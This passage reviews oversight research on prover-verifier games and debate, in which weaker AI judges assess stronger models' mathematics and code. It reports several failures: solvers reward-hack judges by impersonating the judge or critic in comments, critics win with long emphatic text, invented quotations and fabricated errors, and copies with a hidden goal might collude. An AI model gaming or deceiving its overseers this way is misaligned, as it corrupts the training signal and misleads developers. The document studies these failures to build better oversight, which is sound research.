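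An mnip verifier could have solved the task by ignoring one prover and playing nip with the other, so the failure of mnip must come from learning rather than from the protocol itself.

Another test varied the size of the verifier's network and replaced the trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but was large enough to learn how to use the answers. Accuracy also rose sharply once the dataset reached 10,000 pairs.

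Hammond and Adam-Day also tried a version of nip in which the prover should reveal only the answer. This restriction might stop a rival from copying a model by questioning it. A second verifier tries to extract more, and a simulator tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover. The worse the imitation, the more the prover is penalised. Leakage tended to fall as the penalty was made heavier, in line with their theorem for this game.

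### Checking code

The second task was the code example that opened the discussion of justified trust, with GPT-4o as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a buggy one that ran as valid Python but failed at least one test. The prover was instructed to get the program accepted whether or not it was correct, and in debate a second prover argued for rejection. Messages were limited to 150 words.

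Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models for eight rounds by expert iteration, which means fine-tuning a model on its own successful runs. A run counted as successful for a prover if the verifier gave the verdict that prover had argued for, and for the verifier if the verdict was right. Each round fine-tuned the original models afresh on all the successful runs so far.

| Game | Effect on graphs | Effect on code, compared with a verifier trained alone |
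|---|---|---|
| One prover, one message | No improvement | Modest gain in accuracy |
| Debate | No improvement | Modest gain in accuracy, but too many rejections |
| One prover, several rounds (nip) | Almost perfect | Accuracy up about 11% |
| Two separated provers (mnip) | No improvement | Accuracy up about 11%, and the fewest programs always misjudged |

In theory, nip and mnip have low worst-case error at equilibrium, and mnip's result on programs that are always misjudged fits this prediction. But the printed mnip conversations contain little cross-examination, so mnip's lead may not come from the verifier comparing the provers' answers.

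The verifiers in nip and mnip did better than those in the other games mainly by rejecting fewer correct programs. In proof-system terms, the two games improved completeness more clearly than soundness.

Even before any fine-tuning, the verifier did better with a prover than alone at every level of difficulty, so some of the benefit did not depend on training. The graph task had a random prover as a control, but the code task used a verifier working alone as the comparison. The code results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the prover's contribution and how much came from asking questions and reading more text before deciding.

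### The collapse towards rejection

The solo verifier and the verifier in debate rejected too many programs from the start, and expert iteration made this worse. Suppose a verifier cannot tell correct programs from buggy ones and rejects 80% of both kinds. In 100 runs, half of them with correct programs, it rightly accepts 10 correct programs and rejects 40 buggy ones. Expert iteration trains only on these 50 runs, and 80% of them end in rejection. The 40 correct programs it wrongly rejected are left out, so nothing in the data corrects the bias. If fine-tuning makes the most common verdict more likely, the bias grows with each round.

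Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is "stabilised" expert iteration, which keeps some runs regardless of the verdict and replaces their verdicts with the right answer. The share of runs treated this way starts at 80% and falls steadily to zero. In the example, the first batch would contain 42 acceptances and 48 rejections instead of 10 and 40.

This greatly reduced the collapse. It changed the games' average accuracy only slightly, raising it in some and lowering it in others. But in every game it reduced the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged, and debate did particularly well.

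Debate may have suffered most from the original scheme because the two sides have unequal tasks. The prover arguing for rejection only has to claim that one line contains a bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. The debaters also did not always try to win. In one debate after training, the prover defending the program said unprompted that the program might undercount, and the verifier rejected it.

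The stabilised scheme also made the solo verifier much more accurate. The 11% gain for nip and mnip was measured against a solo verifier that training had biased towards rejection, so it probably overstates how much the provers helped.

The provers did prevent another problem. Under both training schemes, the solo verifier's results on individual programs moved towards being right in all ten test runs or wrong in all ten. Repeating the check would not correct errors made in every run. With provers, training left the spread of results almost unchanged in most of the games.

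### The gap between theory and test

Hammond and Adam-Day's theorems describe a verifier that commits to its strategy first, and losses that depend on the hardest inputs. In the experiments, the players learned from average results, without the Stackelberg corrections. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge in their conference slides that these equilibria are hard to reach and that training algorithms still need much progress.

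The measure of worst-case performance is also rough, because it counts only programs that the verifier misjudges in all ten runs. A program that the verifier misjudges 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of being counted, so the measure misses many serious weaknesses.

The bugs may have been easier to catch than those a dishonest prover would choose, because GPT-4o-mini planted them and the provers had to defend whatever bug they were given. The theorems also cover a prover that writes its own programs, if those programs are among the possible inputs, but the experiment did not include such a prover.

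Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that two tasks are far from representative. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models. A stronger verifier might need less help with these programs, and a stronger prover might mislead it more often, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about today's systems.

### Later training methods

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work. A solver learns only to answer correctly, and a translator rewrites its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. The solver and translator were based on Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

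| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee point out that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason privately before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

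Their training reward differs from the one in their proof, where the honest translator tries to make even the solver's wrong answers convincing. In training, the translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer more convincing than average. This change probably makes the verifier's task easier, but the proof does not cover the new reward.

A verifier can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this in a model that grades mathematical proofs. A second model, the meta-verifier, rates the grader's written analysis, and the grader's reward is the product of this rating and its scores for format and accuracy. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. Because the same meta-verifier was used in training, the grader may partly have learned to get higher ratings without improving its analysis.

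Other methods keep only the dishonest role. In *SPC* (2025) and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model turns correct steps of reasoning into wrong ones and another learns to detect them. In *SPC*, when the detecting model misses a real error, it loses a point and the model that wrote the error gains one. A verifier that saw only corrupted steps would do best to reject everything, so training must also include correct steps.

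*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a problem solver and training a verifier, which act as partners. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, verifiers that learned from a cooperative prover rejected no false claims, which is a good reason to test any such verifier against a prover trained to get wrong answers accepted.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measures how much it helps to keep correcting a verifier while a search program tries to fool it. The search took 250 steps on each of 40 tasks. At each step it proposed 16 changes to a program and kept the one that the verifier scored highest. A frozen learned verifier was fooled within about 15 steps, and the true quality of the programs stayed at 0.178. When the researchers corrected the verifier each round using real outcomes, quality reached 0.297 and was still rising at the end. The corrected verifier scored the search's programs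 0.101 too low, while the frozen one scored them 0.037 too high. The corrections made the learned verifier harder to exploit, but it remained far less capable than a sound verifier, against which the same search reached a quality of 0.869.

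## Experiments that train or test debaters against a fixed judge

Correcting a verifier during training requires real outcomes or known answers, which nobody has for many questions. In those cases, a developer can leave the judge unchanged and add a critic, a second prover that looks for faults in the first prover's answer. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used mathematics problems with known answers so that they could measure the results, but the debaters' rewards came only from the judge.

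### One model in two roles

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition problem, and as Bob, it wrote a critique of that solution. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

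The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. But the players are unequal, because Alice has to commit to a solution before Bob writes anything, and he can tailor his critique to it. He also gains when the judge rejects a correct solution.

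Let J(a, c) be the share of votes for solution a after critique c. Bob looks for the critique that makes J as low as possible, so Alice's best solution is the one that survives its worst critique:

max over a of (min over c of J(a, c))

How well this works depends on the critiques that Bob can write, as these invented values of J illustrate:

| | No critique | Short critique | Long, emphatic critique |
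|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Wrong but persuasive solution | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Without Bob, Alice does better with the persuasive wrong solution. If Bob has to be brief, the right solution earns her 0.55 more than the wrong one. If he can write as much as he likes, he always chooses the long critique, and Alice gets 0.05 whether she is right or wrong.

### A small gain in accuracy

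The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the first, Alice had no critic and the judge rewarded her solution directly, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the second, an answer checker rewarded Alice for matching the known answer. The second method was an approximate ceiling, because no judge could give a more accurate reward.

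| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling, a gain of only two percentage points. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, the figure for Alice alone pools three runs, and the ceiling comes from a single run. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

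### Why the judge's reliability matters more

The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was reward hacking, exploiting the judge's errors instead of solving more problems. When she trained with Bob, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it:

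MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. Suppose Alice gives 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and learns over time to make all of them more persuasive:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 700 of 750 | 740 of 750 |
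| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Extra reward for a right answer | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The last row is 1 minus the sum of the judge's two average error rates. As this value shrinks, Alice has less reason to solve the problem, but a developer who sees only the rewards would think training was going better than ever.

The judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer under debate. For anyone without an answer key, that stability matters more than the two-point difference in accuracy. The 72.6% in the accuracy table comes from the best moment of each run, which the researchers found by checking Alice's answers against the known ones. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training and could easily end up with a much worse model.

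Slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak, however.

The transcripts show that when Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When she trained by debating Bob, she did not develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

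The researchers suspect that persuasion carries over so well to new problems because tricks of this kind work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, rewards from the answer checker carried over much less well to new problems, while rewards from the judge were less affected. Training on even a few problems where hacking earns reward may therefore teach a model to hack everywhere.

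To see whether learning had settled, the researchers paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%, with no clear sign of cycling. This is a weaker test than the one Anil and colleagues used, in which a prover kept training against a frozen opponent. A new Bob trained at length against a fixed Alice might still find critiques that beat her.

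### When the critic exploits the judge

The first attempts at debate failed. The judge favoured long critiques, so without a length limit Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This matches the last column of the table of invented votes, where Alice earns almost nothing whatever she writes.

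To fix this, the researchers set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and enforced it with instructions and a penalty that grew with the excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy held up. The researchers think that with current models and protocols, training for debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

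A 150-word limit may also be too short for Bob to explain a subtle error. In a recursive debate, he only has to point to one step, but here the judge has to decide after a single critique. The judge also rules on Alice's final answer and not on her reasoning, so even if Bob finds a real flaw and the judge accepts it, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether her answer is right.

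Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. Later he rarely did, because his reward was 1 − r regardless of the prompt. Prompting him to attack led to the same behaviour. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, which convinced the judge, and quibbled about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes.

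The researchers accept that Bob may lie because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. His critiques matter to them only for their effect on her. This reasoning holds as long as his lies hurt right answers less than his true objections hurt wrong ones. If both do equal damage, Alice can't learn anything from the judge's votes.

Bob's weaknesses as a critic come from more than a lack of mathematical ability. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the known answers to train him against a fixed Alice. He learned to classify her solutions well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may be too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy, for him to learn much from them.

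### Weaker judges, rebuttals and bad instructions

The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve a problem by itself. Without Bob, Alice quickly hacked this judge. A critique from Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, training against the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as debate without a rebuttal had reached against the normal judge. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, perhaps because its verdicts were already stable.

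The rebuttal takes the last word away from Bob, who had been abusing it. Against the weakened judge, he made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice answered with capital letters and accusations of her own. The exchange still helped, because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

The researchers also instructed the players to misbehave. Alice was told to give wrong answers and did so at first, once revealing the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy came close to that of an Alice with normal instructions, both with and without Bob. Apparently, it was easier to win votes by solving the problem than by defending a deliberately wrong answer.

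Bob's behaviour was harder to correct. With the weakened judge, the researchers told him to argue for the wrong verdict, and he kept inventing errors throughout training. His reward already favours arguing for the wrong verdict when Alice is right. The judge became less reliable as a result, but Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

The researchers call this a mild stress test. A model that follows a bad instruction stops following it once training rewards other behavior, but a model with its own goal might keep pursuing it. Two copies with the same hidden goal could also collude, so the team plans to start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to do so.

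### Does the critic need training?

Two other groups put optimised debaters in front of a fixed judge, and their conclusions seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's. One experiment, from about the same time, used the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment did not train its debaters at all, but simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. The designs differ in ways that matter:

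| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Main judge | Smaller Gemini model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, with a one-word verdict |
| Tasks | Mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics, mostly within the solver's reach | 28 hard programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions |
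| Private reasoning | Yes | Yes, up to 768 tokens | None |
| Last word | Critic, or solver with a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or solver with a rebuttal |

In the Qwen experiment, training with debate made the solver more accurate than training with the judge alone, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the longer version of the debate, it first called the solution correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

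Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Its completeness error is 90%, but the solver still gets more reward on average by being right. A user who relied on the verdicts would discard most right solutions, but the judge might be good enough for someone who only wanted to train a better solver.

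*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes part of the contrast to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems, which may be why the experimenters had to limit its reasoning to create a gap. The results come from one training run per setup, so they are better evidence of what a critic may learn to do than of how much debate helps.

Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. In place of training, it used "best-of-n" selection, which draws n samples at random and keeps the one with the best score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the probability of selecting it is:

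(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution's chance of being chosen rises from 2% to about 18%. Reversing the ranking in the same formula makes the critiques that hurt a solution most the likeliest to be chosen. The researchers could therefore optimise the solver and the critic separately and see which mattered.

Selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but the same procedure raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic generally helped, while selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on average. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

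The average hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because the critic found a specific input on which the program failed. On another question, no critique contained a working counterexample, and selecting the most damaging critiques lowered accuracy. Pressure on the critic seems to help when the critic can find evidence that the judge can check, and otherwise to select mainly for rhetoric.

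In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic at all, and the researchers concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible. A solver that trains for a long time can learn which objections a fixed critic raises and how to get around them, but selection among 50 ready-made solutions gives it no chance to do so. Arcadia Alignment notes that best-of-n selection also cannot find a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, because it works on one question at a time. The group adds that its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

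### Debate without training

Most earlier experiments tested whether debate helps a judge before any model is trained on the judge's verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Debate led to more accurate verdicts on all nine tasks. Judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results of this comparison were mixed when everyone had the same information.

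*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) added debater training, again using questions about a hidden text. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method in that work where a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved the debaters' instructions instead of training their weights. Instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, but in one run deceptive instructions overtook rational ones in the last two of 20 generations.

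The debaters in these training studies had to defend assigned answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a solver would learn to choose the right one. Elasky and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer and let the critic agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem. The study scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. The F1 for right answers combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 for wrong answers combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

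The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer and no critic replies. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99%, 98% |
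| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for two conditions before deployment: the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and the judge checks the critique instead of repeating it. Debate helped in the three pairings that met both conditions. The other two pairings met neither, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not predict whether debate would help.

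Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Google DeepMind's weakened judge benefited from a rebuttal, but it faced a critic that had learned to deceive it. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a good solution and wasn't trained to win, so it probably gave the solver less to correct.

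A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic that doesn't have to oppose is closer to a grading aid than to debate, and that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding balanced verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal agree in their June 2026 follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that their game is not adversarial. In response to the objection about macro-F1, they report Youden's J (1 minus the sum of the judge's two average error rates), which shows the same significant gains. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings.

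The follow-up adds mathematics, where whether debate appears to help depends on the comparison. With gpt-oss, debate reached a macro-F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.682 for consultancy, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Consultancy, in which the solver argued for its own solution, had lowered the judge's score, and debate only brought it back to about the same level. In the three pairings where debate had helped on code and logic, it also beat the judge that saw only the solution, by 15 to 19 points.

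A judge may rely heavily on the critic even when it appears to check everything. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did its own checking in 98% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. But its recall, the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The problems that mislead a critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may have made the same mistakes independently.
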